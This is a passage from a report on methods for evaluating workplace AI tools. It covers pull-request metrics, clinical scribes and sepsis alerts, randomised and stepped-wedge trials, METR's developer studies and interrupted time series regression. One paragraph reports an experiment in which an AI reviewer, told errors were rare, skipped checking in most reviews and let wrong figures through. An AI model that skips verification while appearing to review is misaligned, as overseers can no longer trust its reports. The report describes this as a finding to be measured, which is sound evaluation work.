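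AI-written code isn't always longer than human-written code. In a study by He and colleagues, the median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61 while the number of files in each one stayed the same. But *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) finds that pull requests by the agents Claude and Devin change more lines than human ones, while Copilot's change fewer. *More Code, Less Reuse* (2026) finds little difference in lines added, but scores the agents' code as nearly twice as redundant (0.29 against 0.15). *A Large-Scale Comprehensive Measurement of AI-Generated Code in Real-World Repositories* (2026) reports that AI-written files contain more comments, while human-written files have more duplication between them. No single correction factor can therefore make line counts from before and after the tool's introduction comparable.

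Some of the extra code may also slow later work. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (2025), a study of open-source projects that adopted the AI code editor Cursor, estimates that adoption raised the number of lines added to 1.84 times its previous level. It also estimates that adoption raised the code's complexity by about 9% relative to similar projects, and that doubling complexity would cut the lines developers add later by about 65%. A study that ended after two months would record the increase in output but miss most of the later slowdown.

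An AI tool can change what an outcome means even when the tool does not produce that outcome itself. At the company that He and colleagues studied, the share of pull requests reviewed by a human fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an automated review rose from about 19% to 84%. The share merged hardly changed, but a merge is weaker evidence of quality when a human is less likely to have reviewed the code.

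In hospitals, the record that an AI tool may distort is often the one used for billing. Aslim and colleagues found extra high-complexity visits among doctors eligible for a scribe. Those visits may have involved sicker patients, or the notes may have recorded more of what the doctor did, which allowed the hospital to justify a higher category for the same visit. The documentation assistant in the Romanian study suggests billing codes, so it could change the record even more directly. An analyst can compare the billing codes with something the scribe does not write, such as the number of blood tests the laboratory processed. If the codes rose and the tests did not, fuller notes are the more likely explanation.

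A detection tool changes the count of the disease it detects. Suppose 100 of the people screened each year have a growth in the bowel. Doctors found 70 of them last year without an AI tool and 85 this year with one. The recorded rate has risen by 21%, although the disease is no more common. If the 15 extra growths are mostly small, the average recorded case also becomes milder, and the proportion of patients who recover will rise even if nobody's health has improved.

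A detection tool is meant to increase detections, so the count is a fair measure of detection but a weak measure of benefit. Hersh, in *More Evidence That We Need More Evidence for AI Interventions*, cites AI that marks polyps during colonoscopy as an excellent system that did not show real-world benefit when researchers studied it. The number of cancers that doctors diagnose late would be a more useful outcome, though a hospital may have to wait years for it.

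### The two-way moving target

A warning can prevent the event it predicts. Suppose a model flags hospital patients at risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Without warnings, 50 patients would develop it. The model flags 100 patients, including 40 of those 50, so it catches 80% of cases and 40% of its warnings are right. Once doctors see the warnings, they treat everyone the model flags, which prevents half of the 40 cases. The records then contain 30 cases, 20 of them flagged. The model now appears to catch only 67% of cases and to be right in only 20% of its warnings, although it is as good as it was before.

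The fall from 50 to 30 sepsis cases is the effect of the tool, so it does not bias a before-and-after study of those cases. It does mislead a hospital that judges the tool by the accuracy of its warnings after the go-live date.

The two-way moving target argument adds an earlier shift. Developers train a model on old records, and practice changes while they are building it. By the time the model goes live, doctors may be testing sooner or using different drugs, so the link between a patient's signs and the outcome has already changed. The model's warnings then change it again. Either shift can reduce accuracy, but they call for different remedies. Retraining on recent records helps if practice has changed. If the warnings are preventing cases, retraining can do harm, because the new model will learn from patients whom doctors saved and will underestimate how dangerous their signs were. It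 will then warn less often, and some cases that the old warnings would have prevented will occur.

The part of the argument about warnings is older and better documented than the rest. Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2024) cite descriptions of it from 2013 onwards, under names such as performativity and feedback loops. *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* describes the problem with retraining risk scores that already drive decisions. The University of Michigan's *What's the impact of predictive AI in the health care setting?* quotes the physician Girish Nadkarni warning that careless use and updating of such models will cause false alarms and unnecessary testing.

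The easiest way to prepare is to run the model for some weeks before the go-live date and log its predictions without showing them to anyone. This measures its accuracy under current practice before any warning can affect an outcome. After that date, a hospital needs some patients for whom doctors do not see the warnings. Chen, Sjoding and Wiens note in *Measuring Model Performance in the Presence of an Intervention* that the control group of a randomised trial allows an unbiased evaluation. Without such a group, an analyst can try to separate the model's effect on treatment from the treatment's effect on patients. *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* does this successfully in simulations, but a real hospital would need good records of who received treatment and why.

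### Saved time and moved time

Task time can fall because people have stopped checking the work. In *Counting the Bandages*, Lijo (2026) argues that a measured time saving means little unless the accompanying errors are also counted. The title refers to the efficiency engineer Frank Gilbreth, who saved 44 seconds by shaving with two razors at once but lost two minutes bandaging his throat.

Lijo proposes measuring the errors that remain in finished work, with and without the tool, by having someone audit both without knowing which is which. If the tool saves time but lets more errors through, the decision depends on a break-even cost:

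break-even cost of an error = minutes saved per task ÷ extra errors per task

A tool that saves 18 minutes per task but lets through 3 extra errors per 100 tasks is worth using only if each extra error takes less than 18 ÷ 0.03 = 600 minutes, or ten hours, to fix. Lijo applies this calculation to an experiment in which consultants worked on a task chosen because GPT-4 handled it badly. Consultants without AI took 37.7 minutes and were right 84.5% of the time. Those with GPT-4 and an introduction to prompting took 26.2 minutes and were right 60.0% of the time. The break-even point is therefore about 47 minutes per extra error, which is very low for a wrong answer to a client.

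People can also check less as they come to trust a tool, which would shorten closing times and look like learning in the logs. Lijo tested the effect of misplaced trust on an AI reviewer. When the prompt understated the drafts' error rate tenfold, the reviewer did no checking in 29 of 40 reviews, and a wrong figure got through in 22.5% of cases instead of none. Whether office staff would react as strongly is unknown, but an analyst who sees closing times keep falling should find out whether errors are rising.

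### Different tasks, different averages

People take on new kinds of work once a tool makes it feasible. A Microsoft engineer told Murphy-Hill and colleagues about splitting a huge test project into five files, which the engineer would never have attempted before. *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before* (2026) studies work that developers say they could not do without AI. The effect is strong enough to disrupt experiments. METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, reports that 30% to 50% of the developers in its latest experiment held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI.

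Average time per task is misleading when an AI tool changes which tasks people do. Suppose a developer used to make eight small fixes a week at an hour each. With the tool, each fix takes half an hour, and the developer also completes a six-hour rewrite that would once have taken twenty hours. The average task now takes 10 ÷ 9, or about 1.1 hours, which is longer than before, although every task takes less time than it would have without the tool. Comparing only the small fixes correctly measures the time saved on them but leaves out the time saved on the rewrite. Tasks that arrive from outside, such as faults that employees report, are the best ones to compare because the tool has less influence on which of them exist.

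The choice of average matters even when the tasks are the same. In the earlier help desk example, half the tasks were 10-minute password resets and half were 50-minute network faults. If resets take 14 minutes with the assistant and faults take 40, one of each takes 54 minutes instead of 60. The desk spends 10% less time, which is the figure a manager who pays for the hours needs. But resets take 40% longer and faults take 20% less time, and the average of those two percentages is a 10% slowdown. The geometric mean of the two time ratios, the square root of 1.4 × 0.8, gives a 6% slowdown.

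Lijo found a milder version of this in real data by reanalysing an experiment by Becker and colleagues. In that experiment, 16 developers worked on 246 tasks, each randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI. The estimates below show how much longer tasks took with AI, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Summary | Adjusted for expected task length | Unadjusted |
|---|---|---|
| Typical percentage change per task (geometric mean) | +19% (0% to 42%) | +23% (1% to 50%) |
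| Change in total hours for the same number of tasks | +24% (0% to 53%) | +34% (9% to 64%) |

"19% slower" and "24% more hours" both describe the same tasks. The adjustment is needed because, by chance, the AI condition got tasks that the developers expected to take longer (116 minutes on average, against 106). The two figures differ mainly because times with AI were more spread out, and a few very long tasks add much more to total hours than to a geometric mean. Both intervals are much wider than this difference, and Becker and colleagues reported both kinds of summary. The problem arises when an organisation computes several summaries and publishes the most convenient one.

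An average can't show how many tasks the tool helped with. Each developer did each task only once, either with AI or without it, so nobody knows how long it would have taken the other way. Lijo calculates that AI could have sped up anywhere from 3% to 82% of the tasks. Before-and-after studies have the same limit.

### A checklist for the baseline

The council would have to settle these points before 1 March, while nobody knows which choice would favour the assistant.

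| Decision | Example for the help desk |
|---|---|
| Outcome definition | Minutes from opening a ticket to its final closure, including any time after an employee reopens it |
| Type of average | Total minutes divided by total tickets, with the geometric mean as a second result |
| An outcome the tool does not write | Share of tickets that employees reopen within 14 days |
| Error check | An audit of 200 tickets from each period by someone who doesn't know which period each came from |
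| Task categories | A fixed list, applied by the employee who reports the fault and never by the assistant |
| Access and use | The date each staff member got the assistant, and a record of every ticket where a draft went into the reply |
| Version log | Date and content of each change to the model, prompt or settings, starting before the go-live date |
| Learning period | The first four weeks, with results reported both with and without them |

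## Choosing the comparison before the tool goes live

The council also has to decide before 1 March who gets the assistant first, which probably matters more than anything in the checklist. If everybody gets it on the same morning, the council can compare the spring only with the months before, but if some staff wait, it can also compare staff with and without the assistant over the same period.

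In *Guidance on the Impact Evaluation of AI Interventions*, the British government tells evaluators to consider experiments first and to use other methods only if experiments are infeasible or inappropriate. It does so because access to software, unlike access to a new road, is a setting on an account, so evaluators can often control exactly who uses an AI tool and when. But an organisation can also switch on an AI tool very quickly, which leaves little time to plan a study.

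The guidance suggests randomising access to the tool, the timing of access, or encouragement to use it. Staggered start dates without randomisation come next. An experiment is feasible if the people and outcomes are well defined, the tool stays stable, the sample is large enough, and there is no ethical objection to randomising. Stability is the hardest condition for AI tools to meet, because suppliers update them.

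HM Treasury revised its central handbook on evaluation in May 2026, for the first time since 2020, and left this advice in place. According to HM Treasury's *Summary of Magenta Book Updates* (2026), the new material on AI covers using AI to carry out evaluations, not evaluating AI tools. The flow chart in HM Treasury's *Magenta Book* (2026) also starts with whether participants can be randomly assigned. The change relevant to the council is that HM Treasury now expects evaluators to register their plans in advance, in proportion to the size of the study. A registered plan would stop the council from choosing its comparison after seeing the results.

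### Randomising access

The simplest experiment assigns the tool to staff at random, as the UCLA scribe trial did. The main difficulty for a small organisation is having too few staff. Suppose the help desk has 20 staff, and their average closing times have a standard deviation of 10 minutes. With 10 people in each group, the margin of error on the difference is about plus or minus 9 minutes, so the trial could easily miss a real saving of 4 minutes.

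The council could randomise tickets instead. If 2,000 tickets came with a drafted reply and 2,000 came without one, and ticket times had a standard deviation of 20 minutes, the margin of error would shrink to little more than a minute. The British guidance describes the same solution for 12 officers who check grant applications with an AI system that flags possible fraud. The system could show its results for a random selection of applications, or a random half of the officers could use it each day. The guidance warns that switching between the two ways of working may confuse people and may not reflect how they would work if they always had the tool. Staff may also learn from the drafts and use what they learned on tickets without one, which would make the assistant look less useful than it is.

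Randomising people avoids the switching, but the two groups can still affect each other. If assisted staff take more tickets from a shared queue, they change the work left for their colleagues, so comparing the groups no longer shows what the desk would have done without the tool. Giving each group its own randomly allocated tickets would solve this.

Penda Health, a network of primary care clinics in Nairobi, randomised its clinicians' access to AI Consult, a tool built on an OpenAI model that reviews the clinician's entries during a visit (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025, *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*). A green mark means no concern, a yellow one offers advice, and a red one must be acknowledged before the clinician can continue. Half of the clinicians in each of 15 clinics were assigned to have the tool. Randomising within clinics was important because the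 clinics serve different populations. Some clinicians left Penda before the roll-out began, which left 57 with the tool and 49 without it.

AI Consult also ran for the 49 clinicians in the comparison group, in what Penda calls shadow mode. The model reviewed their visits and Penda logged its responses, but the clinicians didn't see them. Penda could then compare both groups on the share of visits that ended with a red warning unresolved. In the first month, that share was only slightly lower among the clinicians who could see the warnings. Penda checked the warnings, found them generally sound, and concluded that clinicians were often not acting on them. Branch managers and colleagues then coached clinicians, and Penda told each one how they compared with their peers. The share of unresolved warnings fell substantially.

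Without shadow mode, Penda would have known the share only for clinicians with the tool, and could not have told whether the warnings had lowered it or it would have been low anyway. Shadow mode requires little beyond the computing, but a hospital that uses it should decide in advance what to do if a hidden warning reveals a serious danger to a patient.

To measure the effect on care, 108 physicians rated a random sample of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool. Clinicians with AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it. Korom and colleagues calculate that the tool prevented one diagnostic error for every 18.1 visits (a reduction of about 5.5 percentage points) and one treatment error for every 13.9 (about 7.2 points). In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients in the AI group said they were not feeling better, against 4.3%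 in the group without it, a difference that chance could explain.

Despite the randomisation, the study can't separate the effect of the tool from that of the coaching, because only the AI group received coaching on how to respond to warnings. The physicians rated written records, which AI Consult prompts clinicians to complete, so some of the improvement may be in the notes rather than the care. Clinicians who worked side by side may also have shared what they learned, which would make the measured effect too small. OpenAI funded the study and took part in the analysis.

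Even so, the evidence is much stronger than Penda's evidence for an earlier tool. In 2019 and 2020, Penda added automatic rule-based reminders to its record system. Within 12 months, adherence to clinical guidelines was above 90%, compared with a baseline of 40% for Kenya as a whole. This comparison can't show how much the reminders contributed, because Penda was also making other efforts to improve quality and the baseline wasn't Penda's own adherence before the reminders.

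### Randomising the start date

Managers often object to a control group because they have already promised the tool to everyone. The organisation can instead randomise the order in which groups get it. This is little extra trouble if it has to stagger the roll-out anyway, for instance because it can't train everyone in one week. But it has to keep to the schedule, even if a team later in the queue asks to go sooner, and measure the outcome for every group throughout.

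UW Health, the University of Wisconsin's health system, used this design for an AI scribe made by Abridge. Afshar, Resnik and colleagues explain in *A Novel Playbook for Pragmatic Trial Operations* that UW Health was buying the licences regardless of the trial and found it impractical to start everyone at once. The researchers randomly assigned 66 practitioners to three waves, six weeks apart, in a stepped-wedge trial that began on 10 October 2024 and lasted 24 weeks.

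| Weeks | Wave 1 (22 people) | Wave 2 (21 people) | Wave 3 (23 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–6 | Scribe | No scribe | No scribe |
| 7–12 | Scribe | Scribe | No scribe |
| 13–24 | Scribe | Scribe | Scribe |

Before the trial, 20 practitioners used the scribe in a pilot that began in June. During the pilot, the share of diagnosis codes with supporting evidence in the note fell from 79% to 35%, because the notes no longer displayed the diagnoses that practitioners had entered elsewhere in the record. A new template restored the earlier level. Without the pilot, UW Health would have had to change the tool partway through the trial.

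Consultant360's *Ambient AI Scribes Linked to Lower Work Exhaustion in Multistate Pragmatic Trial* summarises the published results. The first two outcomes are scores on a five-point scale.

| Outcome | Effect of the scribe | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Work exhaustion and disengagement | −0.44 points | −0.62 to −0.25 |
| Professional fulfilment | +0.14 points | 0.004 to 0.28 |
| Time in notes per day | −0.36 hours | −0.55 to −0.17 |
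| Work outside working hours per day | −0.50 hours | −0.90 to −0.09 |

The 95% interval for fulfilment just excludes zero, but the gain did not count as significant. The trial split its 5% allowance for false positives between its two main outcomes, so each had to pass a test stricter than the usual 5% threshold.

The saving in work outside hours is less secure than it appears in the table, because randomisation does not protect a study from errors in its routine data. Afshar and Baumann (2026), in *A Pragmatic Randomized Controlled Trial of Ambient Artificial Intelligence*, report that converting the logs to a standard eight-hour day produced some false extreme values. When they removed the top 3% of observations, the saving shrank from 30 minutes to about 11 and was no longer significant. The saving in time in notes fell only from 0.36 to 0.34 hours when they removed the top 0.5%.

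### Why a stepped-wedge trial must adjust for calendar time

Suppose an analyst ignored the dates and compared all the Wisconsin data with the scribe to all the data without it. Every week without the scribe falls in the first 12 weeks of the trial, between 10 October and 1 January. Two-thirds of the practitioner time with the scribe comes after that. Averaged over the three waves, the data with the scribe are more than nine weeks later than the data without it. The comparison would be partly a before-and-after study, with Thanksgiving and Christmas mostly on one side. If time in notes had been falling by one minute a day each week for some other reason, this would have added about 9 minutes a day to the apparent saving, compared with the roughly 22 minutes a day that the trial reported.

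According to Billot (2024), the analysis of a stepped-wedge trial has to account for this potential confounding by time. Afshar and colleagues did so by estimating a separate level for each period, shared by all three waves. The level for weeks 7 to 12 includes anything that affected everyone in those weeks, so the estimate of the scribe's effect relies mainly on comparing practitioners with and without the scribe over the same dates.

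The adjustment assumes that calendar time affects all waves alike. Random assignment makes this reasonable, but with about 22 people in each wave, chance can still produce uneven groups. The third wave began with an average burnout score of 2.74, compared with 2.36 and 2.33 for the other two. The model also accounts for each practitioner's usual level, which reduces the influence of such gaps but may not remove it.

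Everyone had access to the scribe from week 13 onwards, so the second half of the trial has no simultaneous comparison group without it. Those weeks can still show whether the benefit changes with practice, because wave 1 had used the scribe for 12 weeks longer than wave 3. Afshar and Baumann found little sign of such a change.

A stepped-wedge trial also works poorly when users need time to learn the tool. If UW Health had left out each practitioner's first four weeks with the scribe, wave 2 would have had only two weeks of data while other practitioners were still waiting for it. An organisation that expects users to learn slowly therefore needs longer steps.

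Updates to the tool are another problem. Afshar and Baumann point out that UW Health neither controlled changes to the scribe nor received notice of them, so wave 3 may have started with a different product from wave 1. The researchers checked for sudden shifts by comparing AI-written and other notes over rolling two-week windows. Consultant360 reports that they saw no drift in the software's performance. This check would catch a sudden failure more easily than a gradual improvement.

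### Randomising encouragement

If everyone already has the tool, perhaps because it came with an office software licence, an evaluator can choose people at random for training or reminders and leave the rest alone. Nobody loses access, so this is the easiest experiment for managers and staff to accept.

Suppose every member of staff at a large help desk already has the assistant, and the council invites a random half to a training session. Afterwards, the invited staff use it on 60% of tickets and the others on 30%. If the invited group's average closing time is 1.2 minutes shorter, the encouragement saved 1.2 minutes per ticket. Dividing by the difference in use gives the saving on the tickets where the encouragement led someone to use the assistant:

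1.2 ÷ (0.60 − 0.30) = 4 minutes

To find an effect of 4 minutes, the trial has to detect a difference of 1.2 minutes, which takes about 11 times as many people as an experiment in which one group always used the assistant and the other never did. If training barely changes use, the estimate becomes unreliable because a small error in the outcome is divided by a number close to zero.

The calculation also assumes that the training affects closing times only by increasing use of the assistant. A session that also teaches staff how to diagnose network faults would break this assumption. HM Treasury's *Magenta Book Annex A* adds that such an estimate applies only to people on the margin, here those who use the assistant more because of the encouragement. The estimate does not measure how much the assistant helps enthusiasts who would have used it anyway, or sceptics who ignored the invitation.

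### Sites that start on different dates

If nothing can be randomised, staggered start dates still provide a comparison, because the sites that have not started yet show how the outcome is changing without the tool. The analyst compares changes between sites using difference-in-differences. The design needs almost no extra resources if the organisation is already rolling out in stages, and it can also use past records. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, used the different dates on which 718 firms adopted AI coding assistants and agents. They found that both raised coding productivity, but the gains did not carry through fully to software output, and code reviews took longer with agents.

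The weakness of this comparison is that somebody chose the start dates. If the keenest sites or those in most trouble go first, their outcomes may already be changing differently from the others'. The council can reduce this risk by basing the order on something unrelated to closing times, such as the date each building gets new computers. It should also record why each site got its date, because an analyst may be unable to work it out a year later.

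When managers insist on choosing who gets the tool, another option is a cut-off. Suppose the council wants to give the assistant to the slowest fifth of a large help desk. Staff just inside the cut-off are nearly the same as those just outside it, including in how much bad luck they had in the baseline months, so regression to the mean should affect both groups about equally. Comparing them gives a fair estimate of the assistant's effect. This design, called regression discontinuity, works only if managers follow the rule strictly and many people are near the cut-off, and the result may not apply to the very slowest staff.

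### Only one series

Sometimes there is no group without the tool to serve as a comparison. A council may replace the software behind a shared queue, for example, or may have switched on an AI assistant for everyone last year. Evaluators must then rely on the organisation's own record over time, using an uncontrolled before-and-after study or an interrupted time series. HM Treasury considers an interrupted time series most useful when a change reaches a whole population at a clear date, as a new law does.

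This is the cheapest option, but its results are the least certain because the data don't directly measure the change that would have happened without the tool. Before choosing it, the council should check that the obstacle to a stronger comparison is real. "Everyone needs it now" often means that everyone will get it within three months, which is enough time to introduce the tool in a random order.

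### When people refuse to work without the tool

Experiments can fail too, and the best-documented case involves software developers. In a 2025 experiment, Becker and colleagues found that AI made experienced open-source developers slower. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes a second experiment, which began in August 2025 and included 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones working on more than 800 tasks. As before, the developers chose their own tasks, which were then randomly assigned to be done with or without access to AI.

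Returning developers took an estimated 18% less time on tasks with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. New developers took an estimated 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. METR, which ran the experiment, called these data an unreliable signal of AI's current effect, mainly for a reason other than the width of the intervals.

Between 30% and 50% of the surveyed developers held back tasks because they didn't want to risk doing them without AI. These were probably the tasks where AI would have helped most. One developer said they avoided work that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without it. Suppose AI saves 10% of the time on 70 tasks and 60% on another 30, an average of 25%. If developers withhold 20 of those 30, the average saving on the remaining 80 is about 16%. Randomisation still gives a fair estimate for the 80 tasks, but they no longer represent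 the developers' work.

The comparison had other problems. Some developers were less likely to finish tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI, and one finished none of them. If they abandoned the hardest ones, the no-AI tasks they finished would be unusually easy, making AI look less helpful. Developers who ran several AI agents at once also struggled to say how long each task had taken. Some people refused to join, and a pay cut from $150 to $50 an hour probably made this worse. METR concludes that the true time saving is likely to be larger than its estimates, though it can't say by how much.

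Routine before-and-after data have one advantage over the experiment here. Nobody has to give up the tool, so the data include the people and tasks that the experiment lost. But they are not a clear replacement for experiments. The "before" period for these developers is now well in the past, and both the models and the developers' projects have changed since. People also take on different tasks once they have AI, and when they run several agents at once, the time per task is as unclear in a log as in an experiment.

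METR's observational data show that selection can also push an estimate upward. METR collected 5,305 transcripts of work that seven of its staff did with Claude Code in January 2026, and had a language model estimate how long an experienced engineer would have needed without AI. The estimated speed-ups ranged from about 1.5 to 13 times. METR treats these as a soft upper bound, because people use AI where they expect it to help and use it for some tasks they would otherwise have skipped. The developer experiment lost many of the tasks where AI helps most, while the transcripts left out the tasks where people didn't use it. The true effect for a given group probably lies between the estimates the two methods would produce for that group, but METR's results can't bracket it because they come from different people.

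METR lists six alternatives to its original design. The last column combines its caveats with some that follow from the designs themselves.

| Alternative | What it would improve | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Shorter, more intensive experiments, possibly with higher pay | More people would accept working without AI | Whether the effect lasts in ordinary work |
| Observational data, from public code to transcripts | Nobody has to give up AI | Which tasks people choose to do with AI |
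| Questionnaires, combined with time-use studies | They can cover all of a person's work | People judge their own speed-up badly |
| The same fixed task for everyone | Nobody can withhold a task | Whether one task represents the job |
| Tests of AI agents working alone | No developers needed | How much the agents help people |
| Randomising developers, not tasks | Less selection of tasks | More refusals to join, and less precise results |

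Of the six approaches, only observational data relies on routine records. METR has since tried one of the other five, the fixed task. *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot that randomly assigned participants to Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6, both Anthropic models. Everyone had eight hours of working time to make the same program run faster. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Nobody had to work without AI, so people had much less reason to refuse to take part. However, the result measures the gain from a newer model over an older one on a single task, not the gain from having AI at all.

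For an organisation that already uses AI, this may be the more useful comparison, since its decision is usually whether to pay for the next version. An organisation that hasn't started can still ask some staff to wait, because they don't yet depend on the tool. METR had largely lost that option by late 2025, and an organisation can lose it quickly. After the Wisconsin trial, Afshar and Baumann interviewed ten participants, and nearly all said they would be disappointed or would consider leaving if UW Health took the scribe away.

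## Adjusting for the trend in a single series

An organisation with only its own data can still adjust for the earlier trend with an interrupted time series. The usual technique is segmented regression, which fits one straight line to the months before the go-live date and another to the months after. *Segmented regression analysis of interrupted time series studies in medication use research* (Wagner, Soumerai and colleagues, 2002) explains it for studies of prescribing, but the steps are the same for an AI tool.

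### Fitting the two lines

Suppose the council also runs a telephone centre and gives all its staff an AI assistant that looks up answers during calls. The phone system logs how long each call takes to handle.

The analyst first averages the data in the log by week or month. Wagner and colleagues recommend at least 100 observations per average to limit noise. Weekly averages give more points than monthly ones, but each is noisier, and a year of data covers each season only once either way.

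The next step is to plot the points. In September 1981, New Hampshire's Medicaid programme (public health insurance for people on low incomes) stopped paying for more than three prescriptions per patient per month. Wagner and colleagues show that 860 patients who had been taking several drugs averaged about five prescriptions a month for the 20 months before the cap, and fewer than three as soon as it began. That drop is obvious on a plot without a regression. AI tools tend to produce smaller changes, often on top of an existing trend, and these are hard to judge by eye.

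The third step is to fit this equation:

Y = b0 + b1 × time + b2 × after + b3 × time since go-live

Y is the average handling time in a month. "Time" numbers the months from 1. "After" is 0 before the go-live date and 1 from then on. "Time since go-live" is 0 through the first month with the tool, then 1, 2, 3 and so on.

Suppose handling time starts at 12.0 minutes and falls by 0.1 minutes a month for 12 months. When the AI tool goes live, handling time drops by a further 0.3 minutes, then keeps falling by 0.1 minutes a month.

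| | Time | After | Time since go-live | Handling time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First month of records | 1 | 0 | 0 | 11.9 |
| Last month before go-live | 12 | 0 | 0 | 10.8 |
| First month with the assistant | 13 | 1 | 0 | 10.4 |
| Last month of the study | 24 | 1 | 11 | 9.3 |

The regression gives b0 = 12.0, the starting level, and b1 = −0.1, the monthly trend before go-live. The jump, b2, is −0.3, because the earlier trend would have reached 10.7 minutes in month 13 and the actual figure was 10.4. The change in slope, b3, is zero.

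Comparing the two 12-month averages gives a much larger figure. Handling time averaged 11.35 minutes in the first year and 9.85 in the second, a fall of 1.5 minutes. The midpoints of the two years are 12 months apart, so a downward trend of 0.1 minutes a month accounts for 1.2 of those minutes.

If b3 isn't zero, the effect grows or shrinks over time, and the estimated effect k months after the first month is b2 + b3 × k. The analyst therefore has to report the effect for a stated month or the average over a stated period. For the sixth month of the New Hampshire cap, Wagner and colleagues estimated 2.8 prescriptions per patient instead of 5.2, a reduction of 46%.

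The analyst should also decide in advance whether to expect a jump, a change in slope or a delayed effect. Lopez Bernal, Cummins and Gasparrini (2016), in *Interrupted time series regression for the evaluation of public health interventions*, warn that choosing whichever fits the outcome best makes it easier to mistake noise for an effect. An assistant that staff master in a few weeks would probably produce a jump after a short delay. Wagner and colleagues handle a delay by leaving out the transition months or, if there are enough of them, fitting a separate line to them.

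### The projected line is an assumption

The estimate of 0.3 minutes is correct only if handling time would have kept falling by 0.1 minutes a month without the assistant. The table below applies four assumptions to the same 24 monthly figures.

| Without the assistant, handling time would have | Average in months 13–24 | Minutes saved by the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Returned to the first year's average | 11.35 | 1.5 |
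| Stopped improving at 10.8 | 10.8 | 0.95 |
| Kept improving at half the earlier pace | 10.475 | 0.625 |
| Kept improving at the earlier pace | 10.15 | 0.3 |

The data from before go-live show that the trend was straight until then, but not that it would have stayed straight. The data from afterwards combine the trend with the assistant's effect. A good statistical fit doesn't show that the trend would have stayed straight either. In this example the two lines pass exactly through every point, so the regression would give a confidence interval of zero width around 0.3, even though the true saving might be three times as large.

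The best guide to whether the earlier trend would have continued is the reason for it. If handling time was falling because a group of new staff was gaining experience, the improvement would slow down once they had learned the job. If it was falling because callers with simple questions were gradually getting used to an automated menu that kept calls short, the trend might continue for some time. It couldn't continue indefinitely, because a fall of 0.1 minutes a month would bring handling time to zero in ten years.

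Adjusting for the trend can reverse a result. Wilder and Zhou (2025), in *Fostering the Ecosystem of AI for Social Impact*, illustrate this with a hypothetical organisation whose results improve after it deploys an AI system, but by less than their earlier upward trend would predict, so the apparent gain becomes a loss. In the call centre, this would happen if handling time had already been falling by 0.15 minutes a month. The trend alone would then have lowered the 12-month average by 1.8 minutes, so an actual fall of 1.5 minutes would mean that the assistant had made calls 0.3 minutes longer than they would otherwise have been.

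That loss depends on the projected trend, just as the gain depended on assuming no trend, so the illustration does not show that an interrupted time series is the safe choice. Wilder and Zhou ask authors who evaluate AI systems this way to report at least the earlier trend and any change in the population studied.

Waken, Wang and colleagues (2025) list the full conditions in *Multilevel non-linear interrupted time series analysis*. The start date must be known exactly, and a group that has the intervention must keep it. Nobody may react to the intervention before it starts. The composition of the group must not change in a way that affects the outcome, the projected line must have the right shape, and no other shock may affect the outcome from the start date onwards.

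AI tools often fail to meet the condition about the start date because staff take them up gradually. *Interpretation of coefficients in segmented regression for interrupted time series analyses* (Wang, Nonzee and colleagues, 2025) mentions measuring how far the intervention has spread as one remedy, instead of switching a variable from 0 to 1 on the start date. For the call centre, the share of staff with an account would be a better measure than the share of calls handled with the assistant, since staff choose when to use it.

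### Two ways of coding time

Some analysts write the last term of the equation as "after" multiplied by "time", so it starts at 13 instead of 0 in the first month with the tool. Wang and colleagues show that both versions produce the same two lines, but b2 has a different meaning. In the version above, b2 is the jump at go-live, while in the other it is the gap between the two lines at month 0, more than a year before anyone had the tool.

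The two versions give different values of b2 when the slope changes. Suppose handling time drops by 0.3 minutes at go-live and then falls by 0.15 minutes a month instead of 0.1. The first version gives b2 = −0.3 and b3 = −0.05. The second also gives b3 = −0.05, but its b2 is −0.3 + 0.05 × 13 = +0.35. An analyst who read this b2 as the jump would wrongly report that the assistant made calls longer at first. Adding b3 × 13 to b2 recovers the jump of −0.3.

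The confusion can also change whether an effect appears statistically significant. Wang and colleagues use data on Sicily's hospital admissions for heart attacks and similar emergencies before and after Italy banned smoking in indoor public places in January 2005. The jump at the ban was −0.25 per 1,000 people with a standard error of 0.08, which is significant. The gap at month 0 was similar, at −0.29, but its standard error was 0.22, because estimating it means extending the later line back by three years. A researcher who misread the second figure as the jump would have found no clear immediate effect.

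The mistake is easy to make. Lopez Bernal and colleagues printed the misleading version of the equation in their 2016 tutorial while describing b2 as the change in level, and Lopez Bernal, Cummins and Gasparrini (2020) published a corrigendum with the other version. Wang and colleagues cite several published studies that misinterpreted the coefficient. Readers should therefore check which equation a study used before relying on a reported jump.

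### Seasons

A full year of data on each side of the go-live date cancels out the seasons in a comparison of averages, but not in a regression with trend lines. Suppose the assistant has no effect and there is no long-term trend, but calls take a minute longer every January and February. The council switches on the assistant on 1 March. The two slow months fall at the end of the first year, so the line through that year slopes upwards and its projection for March is too high. The second year has the same pattern, so its line starts too low. The regression therefore estimates a drop of 0.84 minutes at go-live, all of it due to the seasonal pattern.

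Lopez Bernal and colleagues describe two common remedies, which are to add a separate term for each calendar month or to add pairs of sine and cosine waves that repeat every year. In their analysis of the Sicilian data, adding the waves changed the estimated fall in admissions only slightly, from 10.6% to 11.5%.

Separate monthly terms do not work with only one year of data on each side of the go-live date. In the original call-centre example, handling time in every month of the second year is exactly 1.5 minutes lower than in the same month of the first. This could be a trend of −0.1 minutes a month and a jump of −0.3 minutes. It could equally be a jump of −1.5 minutes with no trend and a seasonal pattern that runs from 11.9 minutes in March down to 10.8 in February. A regression with monthly terms fits both explanations equally well, so it can't distinguish them. A second year of records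 from before the go-live date would do so, because handling time would fall between those two years only if there were a trend. Sine and cosine waves need less data, but only because the analyst assumes that the seasonal pattern is smooth.

### Why the intervals come out too narrow

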